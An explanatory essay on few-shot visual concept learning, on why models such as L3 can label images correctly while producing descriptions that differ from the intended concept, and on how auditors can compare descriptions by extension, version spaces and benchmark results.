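# Why a few example images do not fix a visual concept, and what a correct but different description tells an auditor

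## How a few-shot model infers a visual concept and states it in words

Few-shot concept learning is the task of working out a category from a handful of examples and applying it to new cases. In machine learning the examples are often images, sometimes one and sometimes a dozen, and the learner decides whether each new image belongs to the category. Most systems return only that decision, but some also return a sentence describing the category. This sentence appeals to an auditor, someone who must judge from descriptions and test results how a model will behave on new images, because it reads like an account of what the model has learned.

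*Learning with Latent Language* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017) describes an early system of this kind, and an example from its appendix shows the problem with reading the sentence that way. The system received four pictures of coloured shapes, all instances of a concept that the dataset expressed as "a red ellipse is to the right of an ellipse". It inferred a different sentence, "a red shape is to the right of a red semicircle". It then correctly answered that a fifth picture belonged to the same concept as the first four. Andreas and colleagues state that they did not cherry-pick the examples in the appendix.

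The two sentences differ in meaning. Only the true sentence fits a scene with a red ellipse to the right of a green ellipse and no semicircle. If the scene instead has a red triangle to the right of a red semicircle and no ellipses, the inferred sentence fits and the true one does not. Someone who marks only the labels will therefore record a success in this case, while someone who marks the sentences will record a mistake.

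### The task, and three things to keep apart

The four pictures form the support set, the few labelled images from which a learner must infer the concept. The fifth is a test image, which many papers call a "query". In *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019) describe the general task as having N classes, K support images for each class, and a number of test images to sort among the classes. The coloured shapes are a special case with one class, four support images and a yes-or-no question about one test image. All four support images are positive, so the learner never receives a picture labelled "no" for this concept.

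Andreas and colleagues point out that any family of models rich enough to contain the right answer also contains many wrong ones that fit four pictures, so the pictures alone cannot determine the concept. Their system gets the extra structure it needs from earlier training on thousands of other tasks of the same type, each with its own concept and caption.

"What the model learned" can mean three different things. The intended concept, also called the ground truth, is the rule the designers used to label the images. The inferred description is the sentence the model produces to state the concept. The rule the model follows is the mapping from images to labels that it actually computes, which may differ from the rule it describes.

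In the case of the red ellipse, a reader can see that the intended concept and the inferred description differ. The rule the model follows is much harder to determine, because it assigns an answer to every picture the model could receive, and one correct label reveals only one of those answers. A model that has output "a red shape is to the right of a red semicircle" may still answer yes to a picture with no semicircle in it. Its description would then be wrong about both the designers' concept and the model's own behaviour.

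### From four pictures to a sentence

The method is called L3, short for "learning with latent language". The language is latent in the statistical sense, because nobody supplies the sentence for a new task and the system has to infer it as a hidden variable. The system uses two neural networks.

One of them is the interpretation model, f(x; w). It takes an image x and a sentence w and returns the probability that the image matches the sentence. The image passes through VGG-16, an existing image-recognition network, and then through two further layers that turn it into a list of 512 numbers, rep(x). Andreas and colleagues took the features from VGG's last convolutional layer because that layer preserves information about where things are in the picture, which matters when the concepts are spatial. A recurrent network, which processes text one word at a time, turns the sentence into another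 list of 512 numbers, enc(w). The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

f(x; w) = σ(enc(w) · rep(x))

Inside f, a sentence is a point in a 512-dimensional space. The English meaning of a word such as "semicircle" affects the output only to the extent that training has placed the sentence well in that space. This training takes place in the language-learning phase, where every task comes with its true description. It adjusts the weights of f until images and captions that belong together receive high probabilities.

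The other network, the proposal model q, averages the 512-number representations of the support images and generates a candidate sentence word by word from the average. In effect, it is an image-captioning model that writes one caption for a whole set of images. It is trained on the same tasks as f to reproduce the true description from the images.

The proposal model q narrows the search for a description. In principle, one could test f with every possible string of words and keep the string that gives the best performance on the support set, but there are far too many strings to enumerate. A sentence also can't be adjusted in small steps to reduce error, as numerical weights can. For each new image task, the system therefore samples 10 candidate sentences from q and uses f to rank them.

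The ranking works by loss, a number that grows as the model's probabilities move away from the correct labels. Since all four support images are positive, the usual logarithmic loss of a candidate sentence w comes to

loss(w) = −log f(x₁; w) − log f(x₂; w) − log f(x₃; w) − log f(x₄; w)

and the system keeps the candidate with the smallest total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one candidate receives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 on the four pictures, and another receives 0.99, 0.95, 0.4 and 0.9. With natural logarithms the losses are about 0.79 and 1.08. The system keeps the candidate with the steadier scores, although the other did better on three pictures out of four, because the logarithm punishes the single 0.4 heavily. A sentence can therefore win only if f finds it reasonably probable on every support image. Nothing in the sum counts against a sentence for being true of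 too many other images as well, an omission that matters for which rule a learner ends up with.

The system then classifies the fifth picture by computing f(x₅; w) with the winning sentence and answering yes if the probability is high enough. It doesn't use the support images again, so everything it has retained about this particular concept is in the sentence.

The system draws ten descriptions from q and can return the true one only if it is among them, while the dataset contains 2,643 distinct captions. The number of draws can affect accuracy a good deal. Andreas and colleagues did not report accuracy for different numbers of draws on images, but they did for a companion task in which the system infers a rule for editing strings of letters. Accuracy on that task's validation set rose from 66% with q's single best guess to 80% with 100 samples.

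### How often the labels were right

The pictures came from ShapeWorld, Kuhnle and Copestake's generator of artificial scenes. Each scene contains four or five non-overlapping objects, each in one of eight colours and one of eight shapes. Every concept is a spatial relation between two objects, which the caption identifies by colour, shape or both. The other two or three objects are distractors. A grammar generated the captions from a vocabulary of only 30 words. There were 9,000 tasks for pretraining, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for the final test. Half of the held-out images matched their concept, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Half of the validation and test tasks used concepts that had occurred in pretraining with other pictures, and the other half used new concepts.

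Andreas and colleagues compared L3 with several learners that did not use a sentence when classifying images. The multitask learner fitted a separate list of numbers to the four support images in each new task. The meta-learner averaged the representations of the support images and measured how closely the test image matched the average. A variant of the meta-learner was also trained to predict the caption during pretraining, but did not use that ability afterward. The percentages of correct labels were as follows:

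| Learner | Validation, familiar concepts | Validation, new concepts | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Multitask | 64 | 49 | 59 |
| Meta-learning | 63 | 62 | 64 |
| Meta-learning with caption prediction | 63 | 69 | 64 |
| L3 | 70 | 72 | 70 |
| L3 with the true description supplied | 77 | 80 | 78 |

With 1,000 test images, each figure has a sampling error of nearly three points either way, so the lead of 70% over 64% is probably real but not large. The multitask learner does no better than guessing on new concepts, as one would expect of a method that has to fit 512 new numbers to four images. L3 is no less accurate on new concepts than on familiar ones.

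The last row is the most informative for an auditor. In that condition f receives the designers' own sentence and doesn't have to infer one, yet it still mislabels 22 of every 100 pictures. The description is correct, but the model follows a different rule from the one the description expresses in English. Some of these errors may be failures of vision. Mu and colleagues suspected that VGG, which was trained on photographs, was poorly suited to artificial shapes, but replacing it with a deeper network trained from scratch on the shapes improved their version of L3 only from 66.6% to 67.9%. Other errors presumably come from the way f encodes the sentence. When the sentence has to be inferred, accuracy falls another eight points, from 78% to 70%, which is much less than the 22 points lost even with the right sentence.

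### How often the sentences were right

Andreas and colleagues write that the system is often correct, although its descriptions "rarely match the ground truth". They do not quantify "rarely" but offer two explanations.

The description language is ambiguous because it allows more than one true caption for the same situation. For example, the system wrote that a cross is to the right of an ellipse, while the caption in the dataset was that the ellipse is to the left of the cross. Scoring by word matching marks such a description wrong even though it is correct.

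The other explanation is that getting part of a caption right can be enough to label a test picture correctly. In the paper's example, it is enough to recognise that the concept involves a circle. If the test picture contains no circle, the answer is no, whatever colours or positions the caption describes. Those other details could be false without affecting the score.

These explanations have different consequences for someone who wants to rely on the sentence. If the language is ambiguous, the description is as good as the true one, but if a partial caption happened to suffice, the description is mistaken and the test image was too easy to expose the mistake. Andreas and colleagues do not say how many mismatches fall into each group. There must also be a third group, because with one test image per task, a poor sentence will sometimes lead to a correct label by luck. Andreas and colleagues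 do observe that the inferred sentences consistently recover high-level structure, such as the presence of certain shapes or relations. This fits the opening case, where the system got "red", "shape" and "to the right of" but missed the ellipses.

*One-Shot Learning from a Demonstration with Hierarchical Latent Language* (Weir, Yuan and colleagues, 2022), a later paper on a related system, measured how often the system's descriptions were correct. Its agent watches one demonstration of a task in a Minecraft-like grid world, writes a description of the task, and then follows that description on a new map. For unseen tasks drawn at random, the description matched the true one word for word 69% of the time, and the agent completed 68% of the tasks. When the tasks required a kind of combination withheld from training, such as building on water after meeting water only as something to cross or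 avoid, no description matched, and the simpler version of the agent, which acted on the description without intermediate instructions, completed under 5%. In that world a wrong description usually causes visible failure, because building a house in the wrong place takes many steps and none of them looks like success. It is much easier to answer a yes-or-no question about one picture correctly despite a wrong description, so the shape experiments could combine 70% accuracy with mostly inaccurate descriptions.

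### Why the sentences looked like a way to see inside

It was reasonable to hope that the sentence would make such systems transparent. An ordinary few-shot learner represents each concept as a list of numbers that no person can read, whereas L3 represents it as a sentence. L3 stops using the support images once it has chosen the sentence, so the sentence is its only record of the concept. Andreas and colleagues describe this as equipping models to "think out loud". They say that the inferred descriptions often agree with human annotations when they are correct, and provide an interpretable signal for debugging when they are not. The claim about agreement fits their string-editing and navigation experiments, where people wrote the annotations, better than it fits their experiments with shape pictures.

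Weir and colleagues argue that text at several levels of decision lets one pinpoint where an error arose, and their results give this debugging claim some support. Completion rose from 68% to 82% when they replaced the agent's description with the true one, and to 97% when they also supplied the true step-by-step instructions. These gains show how much the agent loses at each stage, and the 70% and 78% for L3 can be read the same way. But these figures are averages over thousands of trials, and the comparisons required access to the truth. An auditor who has a single sentence and does not know the intended concept cannot make them.

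A person reads "semicircle" in its ordinary sense, while the model passes the word to f, which interprets it according to its training. The two interpretations can differ because of semantic drift, which *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) defines as the use of messages in ways inconsistent with their original meanings. The paper studies pairs of networks in which one writes instructions and the other acts on them, a kind of training that earlier work had found prone to drift. It proves that training on many tasks at once eliminates drift in a well-studied family of signalling games, and finds that it reduces drift in a complex strategy game. The shape classifier is less exposed to drift because both of its networks learn from true captions and nothing rewards them for developing a private code. Still, its 22% error rate when given the true sentence shows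 that its labels can often depart from the usual meanings of the words, even if the words roughly keep those meanings.

In *Verbalized Machine Learning*, Xiao, Bamler and colleagues (2024) keep a large language model frozen and learn only its text prompt. After each batch of examples, a second language model examines the errors and rewrites the prompt. They list the work on latent language among their forerunners and share its hope of interpretability, writing that a linguistic parameterization makes models "fully interpretable and adjustable". "Adjustable" seems fair, but "fully interpretable" is too strong because, as the notation f(x; w) shows, the labels depend on both the text and the network that processes it, and only the text can be read.

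### Leaving the sentence out

Mu and colleagues tested whether L3's advantage comes from the sentence by removing it. Their alternative, language-shaped learning, averages the support images into a prototype and compares the test image with it, like the meta-learner. During training, a small decoder must also reproduce the true caption from the prototype, and the training objective is the classification loss plus a weighted caption loss. At test time they discard the decoder, so the model classifies without producing a description and runs up to 50 times faster than L3.

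On a rebuilt version of the shape dataset, the meta-learner scored 60.6%, L3 66.6% and the new model, which makes its decisions without a sentence, 67.3%. Scores on the rebuilt version were three or four points lower than the original ones, which Mu and colleagues attribute to their reimplementation and the new data. On photographs of birds, with five species to choose from and one support image for each, L3 scored 54.0%, the meta-learner 58.0% and the new model 61.2%. L3's descriptions of the birds were sometimes clearly wrong about colours or beaks. Mu and colleagues conclude that L3's gains probably came from the way captions shaped its image representations during training, and that making a model base each decision on a sentence can hurt its performance.

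The caption-predicting meta-learner of 2017 looks much like their own model, but it had shown no gain on the test set. They attribute this to its use of separate networks for support and test images, only one of which was trained on captions, so the other overfitted.

A model with no sentence gets the same six-point lead, so the lead doesn't depend on the sentence, and L3's good labels are little evidence that its descriptions are right. Consistent with this, one of their ablations found that their model did about as well as before when the word order of the training captions for the shapes was shuffled. This suggests that most of the useful information came from the colours and shapes mentioned rather than the grammar connecting them.

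Current vision-language models, which are single large networks that accept text and images together, have replaced both systems. They do the same job from a prompt that contains the labelled support images and the test image. In *Bongard-RWR+* (2025), a benchmark of puzzles in which two groups of images differ by one concept, the model must give a concept, an explanation and an answer in one response. Some recent methods still propose candidates and then select among them. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026) samples 12 candidate rules from a prompted model and passes them to a verifier for scoring. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) uses separate calls to one model to propose attributes, eliminate those that the negative images rule out, and classify the test image.

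These models are far more capable than a recurrent network with a 30-word vocabulary, though not uniformly. Ogata and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 4 Argon on synthetic animals, with one positive example and a few negatives. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the accuracy on positives and on negatives, so guessing earns 0.5. With a bare prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.71 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.75. These scores rose to 0.89 and 0.90 when the prompt stated that the concept was a single shape, texture or pattern.

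In L3, the support images could affect the answer only through the chosen sentence. When a model is prompted to state a concept and answer in a single response, however, the support images are still present as it answers. The answer can therefore depend on them directly, and the stated concept may play a large part or none. Langenfeld and colleagues point out that in earlier tests where models state a rule and then apply it, a model may claim to separate spirals from non-spirals but rely on some other cue.

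## When two descriptions pick out the same images

The mismatches that Andreas and colleagues did not count could be differences of wording or differences of concept. Telling them apart requires a criterion for when two sentences give the same description. Philosophers of language have long worked on that problem, and two of their terms apply to images with little change.

### Extension and intension

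The extension of a general term, such as "creature with a heart", is the class of things it is true of. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) pairs this term with "creature with a kidney". The two terms may have the same extension, if every animal with one organ also has the other, but they differ in meaning. Someone who understands both would still have to examine animals to find out whether any has a heart but no kidney. The terms' agreement in extension rests on what Quine calls "accidental matters of fact".

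The two phrases differ in intension, a term Carnap defined precisely in *Meaning and Necessity* (1947). Two predicates have the same extension if they hold for the same individuals, and the same intension if the rules of the language guarantee this without any appeal to facts. To spell out that guarantee, Carnap used state-descriptions. For every simple sentence of a language, such as "a is red", a state-description includes either that sentence or its negation, so it is a complete account of one way things could be. Two sentences have the same intension if they hold in exactly the same state-descriptions, and the same extension if they are both true or both false in the one that fits the actual world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* compares state-descriptions to possible worlds and quotes David Lewis's reading of an intension as a function that determines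 extensions. Given a possible world, the function gives whatever the term applies to there.

For a few-shot model, the extension of a description is the set of images it applies to. The parallel to Carnap is close for drawings of coloured shapes. A list of every object's colour, shape and position determines whether any caption in the dataset is true of the drawing, much as a state-description determines the truth of every sentence. The set of all possible drawings that fit a caption corresponds to what Carnap called the range of a sentence, the set of state-descriptions in which it holds, and he allowed that the range could stand in for the sentence's intension. Two descriptions can therefore agree on four drawings and still differ greatly in meaning, but if they agree on all possible drawings, they mean nearly the same thing. Calling them extensionally equivalent is informative only if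 the domain of images is specified.

### Four grades of agreement

Write d(x) = 1 if description d applies to image x, and d(x) = 0 if it does not. Two descriptions d and e agree over a collection of images when d(x) = e(x) for every x in the collection. An auditor may meet claims of agreement over any of these collections:

1. every possible image
2. every image that a given source can produce, where the source might be a drawing program or a particular camera
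3. the test set together with the support set
4. the support set

The test set alone would not be enough in the third line, because its images are different from those in the support set. Two descriptions could agree on every test image and still disagree on a support image.

If the test and support images both come from the source, each collection on the list contains the next, so each grade of agreement implies the ones below it. The condition about the source is needed because two descriptions that agree on every image a drawing program can produce may disagree on a test set of photographs.

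None of the implications holds in reverse. For example, any picture that fits "a magenta triangle is to the left of a magenta pentagon" also fits "a magenta triangle is to the left of a pentagon". If the support set consists of four positive examples of the first sentence, the two sentences agree on all four. But only the second fits a picture with a magenta triangle on the left, a green pentagon to its right, and a white circle and a yellow cross elsewhere. If the test set contains that picture, the sentences agree on the support set and disagree on the test set. If the test set contains no such picture, they agree on both sets, but the ShapeWorld generator can still produce one on which they disagree.

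The remaining step, from agreement on every image in a source to agreement on every possible image, fails for a different reason. The scenes that Andreas and colleagues used have four or five objects each. Adding "and the picture contains fewer than six objects" to a caption would change no label in that source, but the original and longer captions can give different labels to a picture with six objects.

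### The six pairs in the appendix

The appendix to *Learning with Latent Language* lists six pairs of descriptions for the shape task, each with the true description first and the inferred one second. The table adds the logical relation between the two and whether the system labelled its test picture correctly.

| True description | Inferred description | Relation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| a red ellipse is to the right of an ellipse | a red shape is to the right of a red semicircle | independent | right |
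| a shape is below a white ellipse | a white shape is to the left of a yellow ellipse | independent | wrong |
| a magenta triangle is to the left of a magenta pentagon | a magenta triangle is to the left of a pentagon | true entails inferred | right |
| a green pentagon is to the right of a yellow shape | a green shape is to the right of a red semicircle | independent | right |
| a red circle is above a magenta semicircle | a green triangle is above a red circle | independent | wrong |
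| a white ellipse is to the left of a green cross | a green cross is to the right of a white ellipse | equivalent | right |

"The white ellipse is to the left of the green cross" and "the green cross is to the right of the white ellipse" are true of exactly the same images, provided one reads "left" and "right" from the viewer's side of the picture. This equivalence follows from the meanings of the English words, but L3 encodes each sentence separately, and nothing in the training forces the two encodings to match. The system could therefore in principle label a picture differently under each sentence.

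In the magenta pentagon case, the inferred sentence can only be wrong by being too broad, accepting every picture it should and also some it should reject. A support set of only positive examples can never reveal this mistake. Revealing it requires a negative example that the inferred sentence wrongly accepts.

"Independent" means that each sentence can be true without the other. In the red ellipse example, a scene without semicircles can fit only the true sentence, and a scene without ellipses can fit only the inferred one. Both sentences are true of a row with a green ellipse, a red semicircle and a red ellipse, from left to right, so four support pictures like that would not distinguish them. Whether independent sentences agree on the support set depends on the pictures and can't be worked out from the words. L3's method of choosing a sentence doesn't guarantee agreement either, because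 the interpretation model's judgment of fit can differ from the sentence's English meaning.

Six pairs are too few to estimate a rate, even without cherry-picking, but they give some idea of how the mismatches divide. In one pair the descriptions differ only in wording, in another one description is slightly too broad, and in the other four they describe different concepts. Both wrong labels are among those four.

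### Comparing descriptions by their answers

Graders often compare the words of an inferred description with those of the reference sentence. If they require an exact match, all six pairs fail, including the converses.

A more lenient grader that gives credit for shared words is worse in one respect, because it can rank a wrong description above a right one. The system's description of the white ellipse differs from the reference sentence by five replaced words out of eleven, while its description of the magenta pentagon differs by one deleted word. The pentagon description therefore scores better, even though it is too broad and the ellipse description is exactly right. Ignoring word order doesn't help. "A green cross is to the left of a white ellipse" contains the same eleven words as the reference sentence about the ellipse and would earn full marks, but it reverses the two shapes' positions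 in a picture with one cross and one ellipse.

Exact matching at least doesn't pass wrong descriptions. Weir and colleagues found that 69% of the descriptions in their grid world matched word for word, so 69% is the minimum share that were correct, as long as the words keep their usual meanings.

The alternative is to ignore the wording and compare the labels that two descriptions assign. *CURI* (Vedantam, Szlam and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark for learning concepts from a few scenes, does this for concepts written as short programs in a formal grammar, such as "for every object x, the shape of x is a sphere". Each image comes with a schema, a file listing the properties of all its objects, and a program run on the schema returns true or false. Vedantam and colleagues ran their programs on 990,000 images and grouped together those that returned the same answer on every image.

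The researchers grouped equivalent rules for a practical reason. In one experiment, they randomly split the rules into training and test sets to see whether a model can learn concepts it has not met. If "A > B" were in the training set and "B < A" in the test set, the model would get credit for learning a new concept when it had already seen the same one written differently. They therefore keep all the rules in a group in the same set. Most groups contain a single rule, but the largest contain about 80.

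Duplicate rules are easy to overlook in a written list. For one of their example tasks, Vedantam and colleagues print five alternative rules. Two say that every object is a sphere or green, with the terms in a different order, and another two say that every object is a sphere or purple, so the list has only three distinct rules. Anyone counting the descriptions compatible with some images must first decide whether to count sentences or the sets of images they pick out.

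Some members of a group are not logically equivalent and agree only because of the images in the dataset. Vedantam and colleagues give the example of "location greater than 8" and "size greater than 0.7". Positions in the dataset run from 1 to 8 and the only sizes are 0.35 and 0.70, so neither condition is ever met. Both return "false" 990,000 times and are therefore grouped together, just as "A > B" and "B < A" are. Vedantam and colleagues acknowledge that some rules are truly synonymous while others are so only for the images they work with. Their procedure compares only the answers, so it can't distinguish the two cases, but rendering a larger object would show that the two conditions in the example differ.

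The procedure doesn't establish agreement over the whole source either, since 990,000 images are a sample of what the renderer can draw. If two rules differ on one image in a million, a random sample of that size will miss the difference about 37% of the time. For most purposes a difference that small is negligible, but it could matter if somebody cares about the rare image.

The same check should be feasible for ShapeWorld, because its captions come from formal representations of meaning that a program could evaluate on a scene. It is much harder for photographs, which have no schema, so a person or another model has to judge whether each description applies.

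### A hard case: shiny and metal

CURI uses the renderer from *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016), a dataset of cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, eight colours and two materials, a shiny "metal" and a matte "rubber". The descriptions "there is a metal cube" and "there is a shiny cube" agree on every image the CLEVR generator can produce, because it gives the shiny finish to all metal objects and no others.

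Photographs can show a glazed ceramic cube, which is shiny but not metal, or a block of rusty iron, which is metal but not shiny. An auditor who compared the two descriptions on a million CLEVR images would find no difference between them, and would still not know which one a model would follow in photographs of a kitchen.

One might object that in CLEVR "metal" means "shiny". People who work with the dataset sometimes stipulate this themselves. *Zero-Shot Visual Reasoning by Vision-Language Models* (2024) includes a prompt for a model that must answer CLEVR questions without seeing the image, with the assumption that any metal object is shiny and any rubber object is not. This assumption works like what Carnap called a meaning postulate. He suggested in 1952 that such stipulations could narrow the set of state-descriptions. Once those with matte metal or shiny rubber are excluded, the two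 descriptions hold in exactly the same remaining ones.

Quine had pointed out a year earlier why some such narrowing is necessary. If "John is a bachelor" and "John is married" both count as simple sentences, both will be true in some state-description, so somebody has to decide which combinations are possible before asking what holds in all of them. The designers of CLEVR ruled out matte metal when they wrote the renderer. That is reasonable for CLEVR, but real kitchens contain matte metal objects. An auditor who refers to "every possible image" is therefore choosing a domain, which ought to include any image the model might be given in use.

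CLEVR's labels come from a record of the scene that states each object's material, but a photograph has no such record. A steel ball and a plastic ball with a chrome finish can produce indistinguishable photographs. If "metal" refers to the substance, the image alone doesn't determine whether the description applies, so the description picks out no set of images and has no extension. One can restore an extension by letting "metal" mean "looks like metal", or keep the ordinary meaning and compare descriptions over scenes instead of images. CLEVR gives no reason to prefer either reading. Quine describes the same situation with definitions, where two candidates may be interchangeable in the contexts that matter but differ elsewhere, and whoever adopts one settles the remaining cases by fiat.

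Even converse descriptions using "left" and "right" are less reliably equivalent outside synthetic images. Johnson and colleagues note that in ordinary use these words depend on viewpoint and context as well as position. They had trouble generating questions that respected this, so they defined the words by the direction of the camera. Suppose a photograph shows a teddy bear facing the camera, with a cup beside it on the viewer's right. "The cup is to the left of the teddy bear" is true if "left" means the bear's own left. "The teddy bear is to the right of the cup" is false, because a cup has no right side of its own and "right" has to mean the viewer's right. An auditor who wants to treat the two sentences as one description of a photograph must first decide whose left is meant.

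## How many rules a handful of images leaves standing

When two descriptions agree on every support image, others usually do too. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, described a method for finding all of them. It starts with a set of candidate rules and removes those that conflict with each new labelled example. The remaining rules form the version space, which contains every candidate that fits the support set. Mitchell discussed the method in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules about chemical spectroscopy.

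If the labels are correct and the intended concept is among the candidates, no example rules it out. Every other rule in the version space is a rival. The number of rivals measures how much the images leave open, but only relative to the set of candidates someone has chosen.

### Seven rules for one camel

Ogata and colleagues use a stock of rules small enough to count by hand. In their synthetic pictures, an image generator has replaced the animals' body surfaces, so one picture might show a camel covered in plain bird feathers. Each picture I has a set of attributes V(I), which for this camel contains a shape (camel), a texture (feathers) and a pattern (plain). A concept is a non-empty set A of attributes, and a picture belongs to the concept if it has all of them (A ⊆ V(I)). Rules of this form are conjunctions, such as "camel-shaped and feathered".

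Suppose the camel is the only positive example. Each of its three attributes may or may not be part of the concept, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. One combination requires no attributes and would accept every picture, so excluding it leaves seven rules. In general, a picture with n attributes allows 2ⁿ − 1 rules.

If we add a negative example, a horse with the same feathers and the same plain pattern, any rule that applies to the horse must be wrong.

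| Rule requires the camel's | Applies to the plain, feathered horse | Fits both support images | Applies to a scaly, striped camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| shape | no | yes | yes |
| texture | yes | no | no |
| pattern | yes | no | no |
| texture and pattern | yes | no | no |
| shape and texture | no | yes | no |
| shape and pattern | no | yes | no |
| shape, texture and pattern | no | yes | no |

The horse removes three rules and leaves four, all of which require the shape. A camel with snake scales and tiger stripes satisfies only one of the four, the rule that requires nothing but the shape, so a learner who took a vote among them would answer no. If the designers meant any camel-shaped animal, that answer is wrong, although nothing in the support set contradicts it.

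A negative that shares k of the positive's n attributes removes 2ᵏ − 1 rules and leaves 2ⁿ − 2ᵏ. A negative must lack at least one of the positive's attributes, so even the closest possible negative removes slightly fewer than half of the rules. With ten attributes, 1,023 rules fit the positive, and the closest negative leaves 512 of them.

Adding more negative examples can't narrow the camel's four rules to one. If the intended concept is the camel shape, no negative example shows a camel, so none can refute a rule that requires a camel.

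### What each kind of example removes

A negative example removes rules broad enough to accept it, and another positive example removes rules too narrow to include it. Every surviving rule must consist of attributes that all the positives share. The scaly, striped camel shares only its shape with the feathered camel, so adding it to the support set as a second positive leaves one rule out of seven, even without the horse.

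How many rules another positive removes depends on how it differs from the earlier ones. Another plain, feathered camel in a different pose would remove none. Ogata and colleagues give an intermediate case, in which the first positive has attributes a, b and c. A negative that has only b removes the rule {b} but not {a, b}, because the negative lacks a. A second positive with only a and b then removes the four rules that contain c, which leaves {a} and {a, b}.

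*MEWL* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of invented words that requires this kind of narrowing. In one task, a made-up word such as "dax" describes where one object is relative to another. If a picture shows the object to the left and behind, "dax" could mean "left" or "behind". A second picture, with the object to the left and in front, leaves only "left".

However, only negative examples can rule out a description that is too broad. L3's four positive pictures could never have refuted the caption that omitted the pentagon's colour. An irrelevant attribute also remains a candidate if all four pictures happen to share it, which is more likely for common attributes than for rare ones.

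### When several rules survive but agree

A learner doesn't always need to narrow the candidates to a single rule. Ogata and colleagues call a support set sufficient for a set of test images when all the surviving rules give the same label to each test image. Formally, a rule h gives a test image J the label y(h, J) = 1 if h ⊆ V(J), and 0 otherwise. Sufficiency requires every h in the version space to give the same y(h, J) for each J in the test set. The surviving rules are then extensionally equivalent over the test set, though they may differ on other images.

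The feathered camel and the feathered horse are sufficient to determine every answer in some test sets but not in others. The narrowest of the four surviving rules requires the shape, texture and pattern, so any picture that satisfies it also satisfies the other three rules, and every plain, feathered camel is a definite yes. The broadest rule requires only the shape, so every animal that isn't a camel is a definite no. Only camels with a different texture or pattern are doubtful, so the images determine every answer in a test set that has none. Even when the images are sufficient, an auditor would still have to check whether the model follows any of the four rules.

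Whether a support set is sufficient also depends on which rules are candidates. For their synthetic pictures, Ogata and colleagues assume that a single attribute defines each concept. This cuts the seven candidates to three, and the horse rules out texture and pattern. Only shape is left, so the support set is sufficient for any test set.

The single-attribute assumption has a large effect because of how the designers built the test sets. Each set contains eight pictures. Two share only the shape of the positive example, two only its texture, two only its pattern, and two none of these. A rule that requires two or three attributes rejects all eight. Without the assumption, then, the correct answer is undetermined for the two pictures that the designers label positive, which are a quarter of the test set.

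A perfect reasoner who considered all seven rules and took a vote among those that fit the examples would reject all eight pictures. It would be right about the six negatives and wrong about both positives, for a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as guessing. A reasoner can therefore score low on such a test without making any error of logic, because it considered a different set of rules.

### Telling a model what kind of rule to expect

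These pictures make up the synthetic half of the Gavagai Benchmark. Ogata and colleagues generated 1,600 pictures from eight shapes, five textures and five patterns, and kept the 1,103 that passed human checks. From these they made 1,809 episodes, each with one positive, one to five negatives and eight test pictures. The same positive and test pictures appear in three versions of an episode, each with different negatives. Changing the negatives changes the attribute that defines the concept and the correct labels. Overall resemblance is a poor guide to those labels, since three image encoders that labelled each test picture by its similarity to the support images scored only about 0.61.

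The bare prompt contained only the labelled pictures, the test picture and the question. The full prompt also named the three attribute categories and stated that exactly one attribute defined the concept. These additions raised GPT-6.1 Terra's score from 0.714 to 0.886 and Gemini 4 Argon's from 0.748 to 0.904. Even with the bare prompt, both models scored well above the voting reasoner's 0.5, which suggests that they favour some surviving rules over others without being told to.

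Ogata and colleagues interpret the rise as evidence that strong models struggle to construct the right stock of hypotheses. But the longer prompt also settles a question that the pictures leave open, so part of the rise may not reflect any weakness in the models. Ogata and colleagues acknowledge this and tested the two pieces of information separately on six open-weight models, whose developers have published the parameters. The results for the three largest were as follows, starting from a prompt which stated only that one hidden rule explained the labels:

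| Model | Hidden rule only | Plus "one attribute" | Plus categories, combinations allowed | Plus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.590 | 0.619 | 0.628 | 0.659 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.631 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 0.607 | 0.615 | 0.601 | 0.617 |

Naming the categories helped Qwen and Gemma even when the prompt allowed combinations and so left the positive answers undetermined. These two models evidently had some trouble finding the relevant attributes. For InternVL, the differences are barely larger than the sampling error. GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 4 Argon were tested only with the bare and full prompts because of cost, so it is unclear how much each piece of information contributed to their gains.

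The categories might help because the pictures contain other details that a model could treat as part of the concept. A picture of a feathered camel also shows a background, a pose and a feather colour, all of which Ogata and colleagues varied on purpose. A model that considers these details starts with six attributes and 63 possible rules. If the horse shares only the camel's texture and pattern, it eliminates three rules and leaves 60. The count of seven rules assumes that the learner already knows to ignore background, pose and feather colour.

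### Misreading the pictures and misreasoning about them

A model can also fail because it misperceives a picture, for example by mistaking feathers for wool. To separate these errors from errors of reasoning, Ogata and colleagues gave the open-weight models parts of the solution as text. In one condition, the text listed the attributes the model had identified in each picture. In another, it listed the true attributes, and in a third, it gave the true rule and the test picture's true attributes. The prompt always named the categories and the single-attribute restriction.

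| Model | Pictures | Own readings | True attributes | True rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.659 | 0.714 | 0.777 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.671 | 0.719 | 0.849 | 1.000 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 0.617 | 0.681 | 0.959 | 1.000 |

All three models apply a given rule perfectly, so any loss in score when they are given the true attributes comes from inferring the rule. This reasoning gap is 0.223 for Qwen, 0.151 for Gemma and 0.041 for InternVL. The perception gap, the further drop when the models use their own readings of the images, is 0.063, 0.129 and 0.278 respectively. Most of Qwen's loss therefore comes from failing to infer the rule, and most of InternVL's comes from misreading the images.

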